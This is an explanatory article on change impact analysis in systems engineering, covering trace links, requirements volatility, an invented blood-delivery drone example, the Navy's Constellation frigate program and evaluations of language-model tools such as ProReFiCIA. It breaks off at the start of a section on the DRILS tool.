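# Change impact analysis when stakeholder needs change during a program

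## Stakeholder needs, derived requirements and trace links

Change impact analysis is the engineering work of finding out, before anyone approves a change to a system, what else would have to change and at what cost. It matters most in large programs. An aircraft or satellite program begins with a fairly short list of stakeholder needs, which engineers turn into thousands of detailed requirements and hand to separate teams and suppliers. During the years this takes, the customer may have second thoughts or a regulator may tighten a rule. Engineers call the rate of such change requirements volatility. When a need changes, someone has to find out which requirements still make sense.

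A person who gives a goal to an AI agent can face the same difficulty if they change the goal after the agent has divided it among other agents. Engineers have dealt with this problem for much longer and have a vocabulary for it.

### From a need to a test

A stakeholder need is what a user, customer or authority wants the system to achieve, stated before any design. Authorities count because ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard for requirements work, includes regulators and accreditors among the stakeholders, alongside users, operators and buyers. A third edition is in draft, but ISO/IEC/IEEE still list the 2018 text as current. Needs can originate far outside engineering, as at NASA, which begins its hierarchy of requirements with US presidential directives.

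Stakeholders rarely state their needs in usable form. *Stakeholder Needs Definition*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), describes defining needs as a series of analyses of risks, constraints and intended use, which involves much more than collecting statements. Needs should also be worded differently from requirements. The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), recommends "The stakeholders need the system to …" for a need and "The system shall …" for a requirement. The difference matters when a project has to cut its scope halfway through, because someone looking for requirements to delete may delete a need by mistake. INCOSE regards that as far more serious than losing a requirement.

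System requirements come next, and state in measurable terms what the system as a whole must do to meet the needs. *System Requirements Definition*, by Katz, Wheatcraft and Ryan, uses the example of a coffee maker. The user needs it to stop heating once the water reaches the temperature the user selected. The matching requirement is that the coffee maker must stop heating at the selected brew temperature, but engineers also have to specify which temperatures the user can select. In the example, they use consumer research and safety regulations to set two temperatures, 96°C and 100°C, each within 2 degrees.

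Engineers work out a derived requirement from a higher requirement or a design choice; no stakeholder asked for it directly. ISO/IEC/IEEE call the higher requirement the parent and the derived one the child, and they tie derivation to "a particular system configuration and solution". A derived requirement therefore depends on the design it belongs to, and a different design would lead to different derived requirements for the same need.

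Wheatcraft (2024), in *Traceability*, gives an example of one such family of requirements. Stakeholders need a device to run on the power already available at its sites. The system requirement specifies 110–120 volts of alternating current at 60 hertz and 30 amps. One level down, the power subsystem must supply 28 volts of direct current within a second of the power-on command. Below that, the power supply must convert 120 volts to 28. The 28-volt figure comes from the design, not the stakeholders, and a team that builds the power supply may never see the original need about site power.

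One general statement can also produce several numerical requirements. *Technical Requirements Definition*, a chapter of NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook, gives the example of a thrust vector controller, which steers a rocket by swivelling its engine. The initial requirement is that the controller shall control the vehicle in pitch and yaw. Engineers turn this into four requirements, each with a tolerance: a maximum swivel of 9 degrees, a maximum rate of 5 degrees per second, a force of 40,000 pounds and a frequency response of 20 hertz.

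Some derived requirements come from budgeting, in which engineers set a figure for the whole system, such as its mass or power use, and divide it among the parts. Katz and colleagues point out that this makes the shares depend on each other. If one part gets heavier, another must get lighter or the total must rise, even if the two parts have nothing else in common. INCOSE therefore recommends linking such requirements to each other as well as to their parent.

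The guides differ on requirements that seem to have no parent. NASA's *Requirements Management*, another chapter of the handbook, lets engineers label a requirement "self-derived" if it comes from local good practice or a design decision, provided that they seek agreement from the level above. NASA assumes that any other requirement without a parent is either wrongly traced or "gold plating" that should be removed. INCOSE denies that self-derived requirements exist, but the two positions are closer than they look because it accepts a risk, a constraint or a trade study (a comparison of design options) as a source. INCOSE's rule still seems better for a project whose needs may change, because a later engineer can follow a link to a trade study and find the assumptions behind a figure. With only the label "self-derived", the engineer could at best find out who agreed to the requirement.

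The chain of trace links ends in tests, which engineers use to verify that a system meets its requirements and to validate that it meets the needs behind them. Katz and colleagues advise teams to set the success criteria for verification when they write the requirement, partly because a requirement that nobody can test is usually badly worded. This is sensible, but it means the criteria are based on the need as it was understood at that time. If the need has since changed, a system can pass every verification test and then fail validation, which happens late, when repairs cost most.

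### Links, reasons and approved versions

To follow a change, engineers need trace links, which record that one requirement, design element or test depends on another. NASA expects links to run in both directions, so that an engineer can go from any requirement up to its parent and down to its children, and on to design documents and test plans. Engineers usually keep the links in a table called a traceability matrix or in a requirements tool's database. Many tools can flag a link for review after the item at either end changes, and a flagged link is called a suspect link.

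Parent-child links are the most familiar kind, but Wheatcraft also lists links from a requirement to its source (such as a regulation or risk analysis), to the test that checks it, and to other requirements at the same level. Same-level links include dependencies, where a change to one requirement forces a change to another, possibly in a different subsystem.

A tool can easily find some defects in trace links by listing every parent without children and every "orphan", Wheatcraft's word for a requirement with no need, parent or source above it. A missing dependency is much harder to find, because two requirements that each have a proper parent pass the orphan check even if nobody has noticed that they depend on each other. Wheatcraft warns that dependencies at lower levels "may not be obvious", and he looks to system models to help expose them. He also criticizes matrices that list requirement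 numbers without the text, because readers can't tell from them whether a link is right. A link is someone's claim that two items are related, and both Wheatcraft and NASA want a second person to check it where possible.

Even a correct trace link doesn't record why the connection holds. The rationale records the reason for a requirement and the assumptions behind it. NASA asks engineers to write it down along with the requirement, because the reason is often not obvious and may otherwise be lost. If a requirement depends on a new technology being ready in time, the rationale should include that assumption. Katz and colleagues also include the source of any numbers. *Requirements traceability* (Sommerville, 2008) treats links to the underlying reasons as a separate relationship to record, alongside links among requirements and links to the design.

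A requirement's rationale helps engineers see when a changed need has made the requirement wrong. The coffee maker, for example, must last at least three years. The rationale Katz and colleagues give is that analysis predicts 1,000 hours of use in that time, enough to last through the warranty. If the company later decides to offer a five-year warranty, an engineer who reads the rationale can see that "three years" is now wrong. The engineer could not tell this from the requirement alone, which would still be clear and testable.

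Before it starts building, a project has to settle its requirements in a baseline, an approved version that can be changed only by formal decision. At NASA, this step typically follows the System Requirements Review, where the customer and other stakeholders agree on the requirements. From then on, a change control board approves, rejects or defers any proposed change. The baseline gives every team the same text to work from. A supplier who builds exactly what it requires is doing the job properly, even if the reason for one of the requirements no longer applies.

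A derived requirement can stay in force long after the reason for it has gone. Its text states an obligation and usually a number, but not the reason, and the people who design to it are often not the people who derived it. It remains binding in the baseline until someone proposes a change, and its test keeps passing, so nothing in routine work prompts anyone to revisit the reason.

Deleting an old requirement also feels risky. NASA has a checklist question about the worst that could happen without it, but only someone who knows why the requirement exists can answer confidently. Everyone else will find it safer to keep the requirement. But each requirement costs money to design for, test and maintain. In the worst case INCOSE describes, unnecessary requirements constrain the design so tightly that it can no longer meet stakeholders' remaining needs.

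### The blood drone

A small invented example combines these ideas. A health service wants a drone that carries blood to clinics. All the numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Item | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Deliver blood to clinics up to 30 km away | Health service |
| N2 | Carry 2 kg | Health service |
| N3 | Take-off mass below 25 kg | Aviation authority |
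| S1 | Range 72 km | 60 km round trip plus 20% |
| S2 | Payload 2 kg | N2 |
| D1 | Battery energy 1,080 Wh | 72 km at 15 Wh per km |
| D2 | Battery mass 6 kg | 1,080 Wh at 180 Wh per kg |
| D3 | Take-off mass 18 kg | Airframe 10 kg, battery 6 kg, payload 2 kg |
| D4 | Motor thrust | Enough for a drone of 18 kg |
| D5 | Launch rail with a 30 kg rating | Must bear the take-off mass |
| D6 | Blood box stays cold for the whole flight | Care of the blood |

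N marks a need, S a system requirement and D a derived requirement. The engineers calculated the 6 kg battery mass, which the health service never asked for. They doubled the distance to the farthest clinic, added a fifth in reserve, multiplied by the drone's energy use per kilometre and divided by the energy a kilogram of battery holds. D3 is a mass budget of 18 kg, which is 7 kg under the authority's limit. The energy use of 15 Wh per km is a simplification because a heavier drone would use more, so a good rationale for D1 would record the mass the engineers assumed.

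The project has recorded these links downward from N1:

```
N1 --> S1 --> D1 --> D2 --> D3 --> D4
                             |
                             +---> D5

D6   (no recorded link to N1)
```

An engineer who follows the links from N1 will reach the range, the battery, the take-off mass, the motors and the launch rail, but not D6. Yet the box has to stay cold for as long as the drone is in the air, which depends on how far away the clinic is. Whoever wrote D6 was probably thinking about blood and insulation rather than distance. If that person had traced D6 to a rule on blood storage, it would even pass the orphan check. The wording also hides the dependency, because "the whole flight" applies to a flight of any length. The thickness of the insulation and the duration of the cold test would both have been based on somebody's estimate of the flight time.

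The health service and the engineers approve the set as the baseline. One team orders batteries, another starts on the launch rail, and a third builds the box. Then the health service decides that the drone must also reach clinics up to 50 km away. N1 changes from 30 km to 50 km, while N2 and N3 stay the same. At this point, every figure that the engineers worked out from N1 is still based on 30 km.

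## Requirements volatility and its measurement

The health service's switch from 30 km to 50 km is a single change to a single stakeholder need. Large programs face many such changes, and their managers want a figure that tells them whether the requirements are settling down. The usual one is requirements volatility. Engineers count the requirements they added, deleted and modified in a period, and divide by the total number of requirements:

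```
volatility = (added + deleted + modified) / total
```

Suppose a project has 400 requirements at the start of a quarter. Over the next three months, its engineers add 12, delete 8 and modify 20. These 40 changes equal 10% of the starting total. The project ends the quarter with 404 requirements, so a manager who watched only the total would see 1% growth and miss most of the activity.

The formula doesn't specify, for example, whether to divide by the total at the start or the end of the period. The choice barely matters here (10% or 9.9%), but a project that added 400 requirements to its original 400 could report either 100% or 50%. The length of the period can matter even more.

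Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell (2004), in *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle*, applied this ratio to one release of a large software product. Each release had about 120 developers and about 8 million lines of code. Over 16 months, staff submitted 78 change requests, 42 of which concerned requirements. Nurmuliani and colleagues reported an overall volatility of 6%, which they called tolerable.

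The monthly figures are more informative than the 6% figure, which appears to be the average of the seven months in which anything changed. Volatility was 6.9% in April 2002 and peaked at 16.85% in May, when reviewers were finishing the requirements specification. It then stayed between about 4% and 7% until August, before falling to almost nothing. The monthly figures add up to about 41%, if the total number of requirements stayed roughly constant. This does not mean that 41% of the requirements changed, because engineers may have modified some of them more than once. A volatility percentage means little without the period it covers, since 6% and 41% both describe this project.

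NASA's *Software Requirements Volatility* treats high volatility as a risk to a software project's schedule and budget. It accepts up to 40% volatility at the critical design review, 20% at the software integration review and 10% at the test readiness review. It makes sense for the limits to fall, because a project about to start testing should have few open questions left. But NASA doesn't specify the period over which to count changes, and whether a project meets the limits can depend on that period. In September 2002, the release that Nurmuliani and colleagues studied had a monthly volatility of about 1%, far below the 10% limit for testing, and a cumulative volatility of about 40%, four times that limit. NASA also cites no study to support the three percentages, so they are best treated as rules of thumb.

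### One change, a hundred consequences

A more serious weakness is that the ratio gives every change the same weight, so rewording a sentence for clarity counts as much as replacing an engine.

Suppose one of the 400 requirements sets how far a vehicle must travel, and engineers have derived 100 others from it. If the customer changes the distance in the last week of the quarter, the engineers record one more modification, which adds 0.25 percentage points to that quarter's volatility. If they then have to rewrite all 100 derived requirements, they add 25 points to the next quarter's figure. Until then, 100 requirements are based on the old distance, but the ratio barely reflects this. Low volatility can mean that needs are stable or that nobody has yet worked out what a new need implies.

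The blood drone has the same problem on a smaller scale. When N1 goes from 30 km to 50 km, one of the eleven items in the table (9%) has changed. Once the engineers have rewritten the five items that follow from N1, from range to motor thrust, six of the eleven (55%) have changed. D6, the requirement to keep the blood cold, may never be counted, because its wording can stay the same.

### Why requirements change

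The ratio also combines changes that have different causes. With a changed need, a stakeholder wants something different from before, as the health service does with its 50 km. With scope growth, the stakeholders keep everything they asked for and add to it, such as having the drone bring laboratory samples back from the clinics. A corrected error replaces a requirement that was wrong from the start, perhaps because someone misread a battery's data sheet.

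The remaining cause, late discovery, is easy to mistake for a changed need. The stakeholders still want the same thing, but the engineers learn more about what providing it requires. For instance, they might find that a box able to keep 2 kg of blood cold weighs a kilogram more than anyone had allowed for.

The cause of a requirements change affects where engineers should look for its consequences. When a need changes, they can start from that need and work downward. A late discovery usually starts in the middle of the design, and its effects can also spread upward, because stakeholders may have to give something up. Scope growth is the easiest to refuse, since the project can still meet its original needs without it.

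Nurmuliani and colleagues recorded a reason for each change request, so their data allow a rough count of the causes. Five of the 42 requests combined several types of change. The other 37 were 21 additions, 8 deletions and 8 modifications. The table sorts the reasons for those 37 by cause.

| Cause | Reasons that the researchers recorded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Late discovery | Design improvement (12), missing requirement (2) | 14 |
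| Changed need | Product strategy (4), obsolete function (3) | 7 |
| Scope growth | Functionality enhancement (6) | 6 |
| Corrected error | Defect in an earlier release (2), redundant function (2), wrong requirement (1), conflict between functions (1) | 6 |
| None of these | Clearer wording (3), cut in scope (1) | 4 |

Some of this sorting is debatable. An enhancement may reflect a changed need, and the request forms often included little information about why a change was requested. But even if all six enhancements count as changed needs, late discovery still leads 14 to 13. Nurmuliani and colleagues list changing customer needs first among the main causes of volatility, followed by the developers' growing understanding of the product and by company policy. Their counts suggest that the developers' growing understanding mattered at least as much as changing customer needs. These counts cover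 one release of one product, and other projects may have a different mix.

The company had no formal way of predicting what else a change would affect, so the study can't show what the 42 requests cost.

### Volatility, delay and cost

It seems obvious that changing requirements make projects late and expensive. They probably do, but most of the evidence is correlational.

For *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002) sent a questionnaire to 430 Australian software companies. They received 92 replies, but 40 of these companies didn't develop software in-house, which left 52 usable answers. Respondents rated a recent project from memory, using a five-point scale for how much its requirements had fluctuated and how hard the stakeholders had found it to agree. This measure is broader than the volatility ratio because stakeholders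 can disagree without changing any requirements.

Projects with higher volatility scores were less likely to finish on time (a correlation of −0.41) or on budget (−0.31). Squaring these moderate correlations suggests that volatility accounts for about 17% of the variation in finishing on time and 10% in finishing on budget. In a separate regression, each one-unit rise in the volatility score was associated with about 63% lower odds of finishing on time and about half the odds of finishing on budget. The paper prints the budget odds ratio as 0.043, which seems to be a misprint, since the reported coefficient gives 0.51. Project size and company size had no significant effect when the researchers added them to the analysis.

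None of this shows that volatility caused the delays. Managers whose projects ran late may remember the requirements as less stable than they were. A weak team could also cause both problems by writing poor requirements and missing its deadlines. Zowghi and Nurmuliani leave causal relationships to later research, although their title refers to "impact".

The study also found that frequent communication between users and developers was associated with lower volatility, as was inspecting the requirements, but traceability had no significant effect. Engineers use trace links to deal with changes rather than to stop customers from changing their minds, so this result is not a reason to give up on the links.

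The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 46 US weapon programs for *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). Requirements had changed in 63% of them since system development began. The cost of research, development, testing and evaluation in these programs had grown by an average of 72% over initial estimates, compared with 11% in programs whose requirements had not changed.

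GAO's 72% average excludes the C-130J transport aircraft because its cost growth was so extreme, according to a footnote. With the C-130J included, the average is 210%. If this is a simple average over 29 programs, the C-130J's development costs must have grown by around 4,000%. Excluding it was reasonable, but an average that nearly triples when one aircraft is added is a poor guide to the typical program. A median would have been more useful. The figures also cover only development costs, which isn't clear from the summary at the front of the report.

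GAO concludes that unstable requirements can have a "profound impact" on costs. Its comparison can't establish this, partly because it counts reductions and deferrals of requirements as changes, along with additions. A program that is over budget may drop requirements to save money, in which case the cost growth caused the change. Programs that have been running for longer have also had more time for both changes and overruns. Many of the programs had other problems too. In the wider group of 72 that GAO assessed that year, 88% had started system development before their critical technologies were mature, which could easily lead to higher costs and revised requirements.

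The gap between 11% and 72% is still too large to dismiss, and it is plausible that new threats or users changing their minds drive up costs. But two group averages can't show how much of the gap those changes caused.

### Do later changes cost more?

Many engineers believe that changes cost far more the later they come. NASA, citing unnamed studies, says a change after the design phase costs 10 to 100 times as much as the same change during requirements or early design.

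In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for studies of whether defects cost more to fix later in a project. Nearly every citation led back to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by Barry Boehm, or to related work. Only nine sources used data from real projects, and four of those were the basis for the book's well-known cost curve, which describes large systems of the 1970s. Nobody can now check much of the data. For example, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not provide the raw figures.

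Some older evidence suggests a much smaller effect. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. On a million-line missile defense system, the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in what they believe is the largest study of its kind. They looked at whether issues took longer to resolve when more phases had passed since someone introduced them, and found no consistent or substantial increase. One explanation they offer is that modern tools make software easier to change than it was in the days of punch cards.

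This is good evidence against a universal rule of 10 or 100 times, but it doesn't show that late changes take little effort. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a development method from the institute where two of the researchers worked. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly helps teams to log their work and could hardly have removed the effect by itself. Still, teams that keep careful logs may also be better than average at containing their mistakes. The researchers also defined the effect strictly, as effort greater than that of all the earlier phases combined, so a smaller increase could go uncounted.

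The larger difficulty is that the research covered defects. Fixing a defect makes the system do what it was always supposed to do, and most of the surrounding work can stay. When a need changes, work that was correct may no longer be, including parts that passed their tests. Hardware adds a further cost. If the health service asks for 50 km before anyone has ordered batteries, the engineers have to redo some calculations. If it asks after delivery, the project also has batteries it may be unable to use. A late change to hardware almost certainly costs more, but how much more can't be estimated from the 171 software projects.

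*Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, says that a late fix is likely to cost a bit more, but that there is too little data to say how much, and that projects differ. This is probably the most defensible view, even for software.

### The Constellation frigate

The US Navy's Constellation-class frigate was late, overweight and over budget. Its design changed extensively, but it is much less clear that the Navy's needs changed.

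The Navy started the frigate program in 2017 in response to new threats and the shortcomings of an earlier small warship, the Littoral Combat Ship. It planned to buy up to 20 frigates for more than $22 billion, according to GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024). To reduce risk, it chose to adapt an existing Franco-Italian ship, the FREMM, and in 2020 it gave the work to a Wisconsin shipyard owned by the Italian company Fincantieri. The Navy initially meant to keep 85% of the original design, but The Maritime Executive reports that it changed 85%.

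Construction of the first ship began in August 2022, after the Navy certified to Congress that the basic and functional design was 88% complete. That figure was considerably overstated because the Navy measured progress largely by the number of design documents it received, with too little regard for their quality. In December 2024, more than two years into construction, the Navy reported that the design was only 70% complete. *Navy Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes construction as effectively stalled.

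In October 2023, the shipbuilder reported that the Constellation-class frigate's design weight had grown more than 10% above the June 2020 estimate, according to a GAO passage in TWZ's *Navy’s New Constellation Class Frigate Is A Mess*. A year later, the Navy put the growth at 759 metric tons, or nearly 13%, according to TWZ's *Troubled Constellation Frigate Is Now At Least 759 Metric Tons Overweight*, which also cites GAO. Delivery of the first ship slipped from 2026 to 2029, and its estimated cost rose by over $200 million.

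The explanations from GAO and the Navy point mainly to late discovery. GAO attributes the weight growth partly to the decision to build with an incomplete design and partly to a failure to understand what it would take to apply the Navy's technical requirements to a foreign ship. In Defense Daily's *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year*, the Navy's program manager, Captain Andy Gold, similarly attributed some of the delay to people not having understood how complex the adaptation would be. On this account, the Navy already had its requirements when it chose the FREMM but had not worked out how much the ship would have to change to meet them.

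But Oakley reported in March 2025 that the Navy and the shipbuilder were still negotiating crucial technical requirements. The Navy was also considering lowering the speed requirement as one way to deal with the extra weight. If it had done so, a survey like the one GAO published in 2008 would have counted the frigate among the programs with changed requirements. Anyone looking only at the averages might then have blamed that change for the program's cost growth, even though the weight problem came first.

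The Navy originally planned to build the two classes of Littoral Combat Ship to commercial standards. During construction, it decided that the ships needed to be harder to sink or disable, and had to redesign major parts of them. This was a real change in what the Navy asked for, although it could also be called the correction of an error, since warships had long faced such threats.

The Zumwalt-class destroyer is a clearer case of a changed need. In the 15 years between identifying the need and the start of construction, the Navy shifted its focus from operating near the shore to operating in deeper water. It has since begun replacing the ships' guns with a different weapon. The program also suffered because it depended on 12 new technologies, several of which never worked as planned or cost far too much. The Navy cut its order from 32 ships to 3, partly to pay for the technologies, and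 each ship cost $10.6 billion, more than seven times the original estimate.

Volatility in the Navy's top-level requirements would have been a poor warning sign for the frigate, because it could have stayed close to zero while engineers redesigned most of the ship. A count of the parts of the FREMM that failed to meet Navy requirements would have been more useful, especially if the Navy had made it before signing the contract.

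In November 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan canceled all but the first two ships of the class, which were already under construction. The Navy had by then awarded contracts for six. Defense Daily's *We Can Do A Lot* mentions a new frigate, the FF(X), which the same shipbuilder hopes to work on. The Navy therefore seems to have given up on this design while still wanting frigates, which fits late discovery better than a changed need.

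GAO has continued to criticize the Navy's approach in 2026. *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (Peck, 2026) covers GAO's latest broad review, which examined 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs. The Cipher Brief's *Why the Navy’s Next Battleship Faces Major Hurdles* quotes Oakley telling a House subcommittee that the Navy and Coast Guard still start building ships before the designs are mature enough, leading to predictable overruns and delays.

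The Navy made a similar discovery much earlier with its Medium Landing Ship, which is meant to carry Marines and their supplies from shore to shore. It had also hoped to reuse an existing design for this ship. Studies with industry showed that none of the designs it assessed could carry enough cargo fuel or meet its requirements for landing on a beach. The bids also came in hundreds of millions of dollars higher than expected, and in December 2024 the Navy canceled the request for bids. This delayed the program, but no shipyard had started building.

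## Change impact analysis: finding which requirements a change affects

The Navy chose the FREMM before it understood how much of the ship its own requirements would force it to change. Change impact analysis should reveal the extent of such changes earlier. Robert Arnold and Shawn Bohner introduced it in 1993, and it is now compulsory in some industries. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for road vehicles, as functional-safety standards that require it.

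Engineers begin with the items that a change request plainly concerns, called the starting impact set. They then work outward to a candidate impact set, which contains everything they think the change might affect. The actual impact set contains the items that had to change, so nobody knows it for certain until the work is finished.

Recall and precision compare the candidates with the actual set. Recall is the share of affected items that the engineers found, and precision is the share of the items they found that were actually affected. An engineer could get perfect recall by listing every requirement in the project, so recall means little without precision.

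### The drone's longer range

Arnold and Bohner's procedure has three steps: study the change and the existing documents, trace the potential effects, and make the change. A change normally needs approval first, so it helps to divide the work before approval into smaller steps.

The engineer first writes down the change and the reason for it. For the blood drone, N1 changes from 30 km to 50 km, perhaps because the health service wants to supply two more distant clinics. The reason matters because those clinics might be able to recharge the drone before it flies home. The drone would then need a range of only 60 km (50 km plus the 20% reserve), and the existing design has a range of 72 km. In this example, though, the clinics have no reliable electricity, so the drone has to make the round trip on one charge.

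Next, the engineer follows the recorded links from N1 to S1 and D1 to D5. Any of these six requirements may need to change, so the engineer has to judge each one. A round trip of 100 km plus 20% is 120 km. At the simplified rate of 15 Wh per km, the drone needs 1,800 Wh, and a battery of that capacity weighs 10 kg. The take-off mass rises to 22 kg, still below the authority's limit of 25 kg, and the motors must lift the extra weight. The launch rail can already bear 30 kg, so D5 can stay unchanged.

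| Item | For 30 km | For 50 km | Do the links lead to it? | Is it affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Range | 72 km | 120 km | Yes | Yes |
| D1 Battery energy | 1,080 Wh | 1,800 Wh | Yes | Yes |
| D2 Battery mass | 6 kg | 10 kg | Yes | Yes |
| D3 Take-off mass | 18 kg | 22 kg | Yes | Yes |
| D4 Motor thrust | For 18 kg | For 22 kg | Yes | Yes |
| D5 Launch rail | 30 kg rating | 30 kg rating | Yes | No |
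| D6 Cold blood box | Flight of up to 30 km | Flight of up to 50 km | No | Yes |

The links led to five of the six affected requirements, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. Five of the six candidates were affected, so precision is also 5/6. D5 is a false alarm because the rail has spare capacity. The analysis missed D6 because nobody recorded that the cold box depends on the distance.

The engineer then estimates the cost. Rewriting five requirements takes little time, and most of the cost comes from work that teams have already based on them, such as the battery order. Because the analysis missed D6, the estimate leaves out thicker insulation and a longer cold test, so the health service would be approving the change based on an estimate that is too low.

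Finally, the engineer reports the findings to whoever will decide. The report should include D5 and the comparison that cleared it, a take-off mass of 22 kg against a rail rating of 30 kg. If a later change raises the mass to 31 kg, the next engineer will see that the rail is no longer strong enough.

### Too many links and too few

One way to miss fewer affected items is to follow links in every direction. Suppose the project has also linked D3 to S2, because the payload counts toward the take-off mass, and to N3, which limits that mass. An engineer who follows every link from D3 goes back up to S2, N2 and N3. The candidates then include nine of the ten items other than N1, missing only D6. Recall is still 5/6, but precision has dropped to 5/9.

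Large projects have the same problem on a larger scale. An engineer can reach most of the baseline in a few steps by following links through the mass budget alone.

Engineers can narrow the search by recording what kind of relation each link represents. Etezadi, Darif and colleagues (2026), in *DRILS*, use four kinds.

| Relation | Meaning | Which way a change can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | One requirement can be met only if another is | From the required one to the one that depends on it |
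| Details | One requirement adds detail to an action in another | From the general one to the detailed one |
| Implements | A lower-level requirement carries out a higher-level one | Both ways |
| Conflicts | Meeting one requirement restricts another | Both ways |

The take-off mass depends on the payload, but not the other way round. If the project records that D3 requires S2, a change to D3 gives no reason to reopen S2, or N2 above it. That removes two of the four false alarms. The other two, N3 and D5, stay on the list, but each takes only one comparison to dismiss. The gain is smaller where most of a project's links are "implements" links, as in an ordinary parent-child hierarchy, because a change can spread along such links in both directions.

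Arda Goknil and colleagues have worked on this approach since 2008. According to Etezadi and colleagues, Goknil's group defined relations such as refinement and conflict in formal logic, so that rules can be used to identify the affected requirements. Such rules can depend on the kind of change as well as the kind of link. For example, if the aviation authority abolished its mass limit, the conflict between N3 and D3 would disappear, and D3 could stay the same. The first version had no fully automatic tool. Later versions did, but at least one required engineers to fit their requirements into a prescribed model.

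Rules can only work on recorded relations, and Etezadi and colleagues warn that industrial projects often record few. Many companies may have no usable links at all. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of companies rely solely on word processors and spreadsheets for their requirements.

Wei and colleagues propose generating the links automatically. In their method, RADIANT, AI agents produce the design models from the requirements and record a trace link for each element as they create it. When a requirement changes, a program follows these links to find the affected elements. Wei and colleagues call this analysis "exact", but it is exact only in that the program overlooks no recorded link. A program that followed every one of the drone's links would still miss D6.

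### ProReFiCIA

A language model doesn't need recorded links, because it works from the text of the requirements. Given the new distance and the phrase "the whole flight", it might connect the two and flag D6. Older text-based tools needed more input from engineers. With NARCIA, from 2015, an engineer had to specify which phrases would show that a requirement was affected. Including "flight" would have found D6, but an engineer would have had difficulty thinking of it.

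*LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tests ProReFiCIA, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one example, from a system that manages satellite data links, the user wants to replace or supplement SNMP, an older network management protocol, with a newer technology. Two requirements that refer to the system's internal use of SNMP have to change, as does a third on network management. A fourth can stay because it concerns working with other systems, but a keyword search would still flag it because it mentions SNMP.

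ProReFiCIA works in three stages. First, GPT-4o receives a description of the change and the full list of requirements, and returns the requirements it considers affected, with a reason for each. Language models tend to overlook items in the middle of a long text, so the second stage repeats the question with only the requirements that the first stage left out. The third stage removes false alarms. GPT-4o ranks the candidates, and a smaller model trained for the purpose judges whether each one matches the change. The tool keeps a candidate if it is in the top half of the ranking or if the smaller model accepts it. If there are only a few candidates, the tool keeps them all.

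Etezadi and colleagues chose the model and the prompt by trying 64 prompts on each of five models. On five changes to the satellite system, GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 depending on the prompt's wording. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall and precision, with more weight on recall. Explaining in the prompt what impact analysis is and what a description of a change contains helped. Telling GPT-4o that it was a requirements engineer made little difference, and naming the technical field made the results slightly worse.

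The researchers ran the main test on 11 other changes to the same system, which has 192 requirements. The changes affected 33 requirements, an average of three per change. A tool that flagged nothing would have been correct about 98% of the time, so researchers report recall and precision instead of overall accuracy.

| Method | Affected requirements found, of 33 | False alarms | Requirements to review per change |
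|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 23 | 9 | 2.9 |
| First and second stages | 28 | 49 | 7.0 |
| ProReFiCIA (all three stages) | 28 | 30 | 5.3 |
| ProReFiCIA with background knowledge | 30 | 35 | 5.9 |
| ProReFiCIA in batches of 100 requirements | 30 | 76 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o, one requirement at a time | 33 | 252 | 25.9 |
| Text similarity, best-balanced version | 15 | 32 | 4.3 |
| An earlier GPT-4o tool for finding trace links | 15 | 156 | 15.5 |

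The last column is calculated from the counts. Etezadi and colleagues report that ProReFiCIA found 85.7% of the affected requirements, averaged over the 11 changes, and that an engineer would have to review 3.0% of the list. About half of the flagged requirements were false alarms. The second stage added five correct answers and 40 false alarms, even though GPT-4o was instructed to select only requirements it was completely certain about.

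The false alarms often came from shared vocabulary. Text similarity is especially prone to this problem. With a fixed cut-off, it found 31 of the 33 affected requirements but flagged 99% of the list, because requirements for the same satellite system resemble each other whether or not they depend on each other.

The misses came mainly from a lack of technical knowledge. One change cited an unexplained "EMC guideline". EMC, or electromagnetic compatibility, concerns how electronic equipment behaves in its surroundings, but GPT-4o failed to connect the guideline with requirements on environmental conditions. To fill such gaps, the researchers asked GPT-4o to suggest Wikipedia pages for each requirement and collected the opening paragraphs of 489 pages. For each change, the tool then added the most relevant extract to its prompts. Recall rose to 95.8%, but the share of the list to review also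 rose, to 3.4%.

The gain of ten percentage points comes from finding 30 requirements instead of 28, and with so few cases it could be partly luck. The result is still encouraging because the extracts were so general. Two of the remaining misses involved indirect effects that required knowledge of the system's technical description, which Wikipedia was unlikely to contain. A project's own documents might help more, although this experiment didn't test them.

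The 11 changes that Etezadi and colleagues used as test data were new, but the system was the one they had used to select the prompt. Although they describe the data as unseen, the test therefore provides weaker evidence of how the tool would perform on a different project.

The table shows that GPT-4o found all 33 affected requirements when it considered requirements one at a time, with no second or third stage. The paper reports that an engineer would then have to review 35.9% of the list, but its own counts give 13.5%, or 26 requirements per change, so this simple method looks much better than the paper suggests.

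### DRILS

DRILS, a newer tool, combines language models with the four typed relations. Two of the same researchers developed it with another colleague in Ottawa and two engineers at General Motors.

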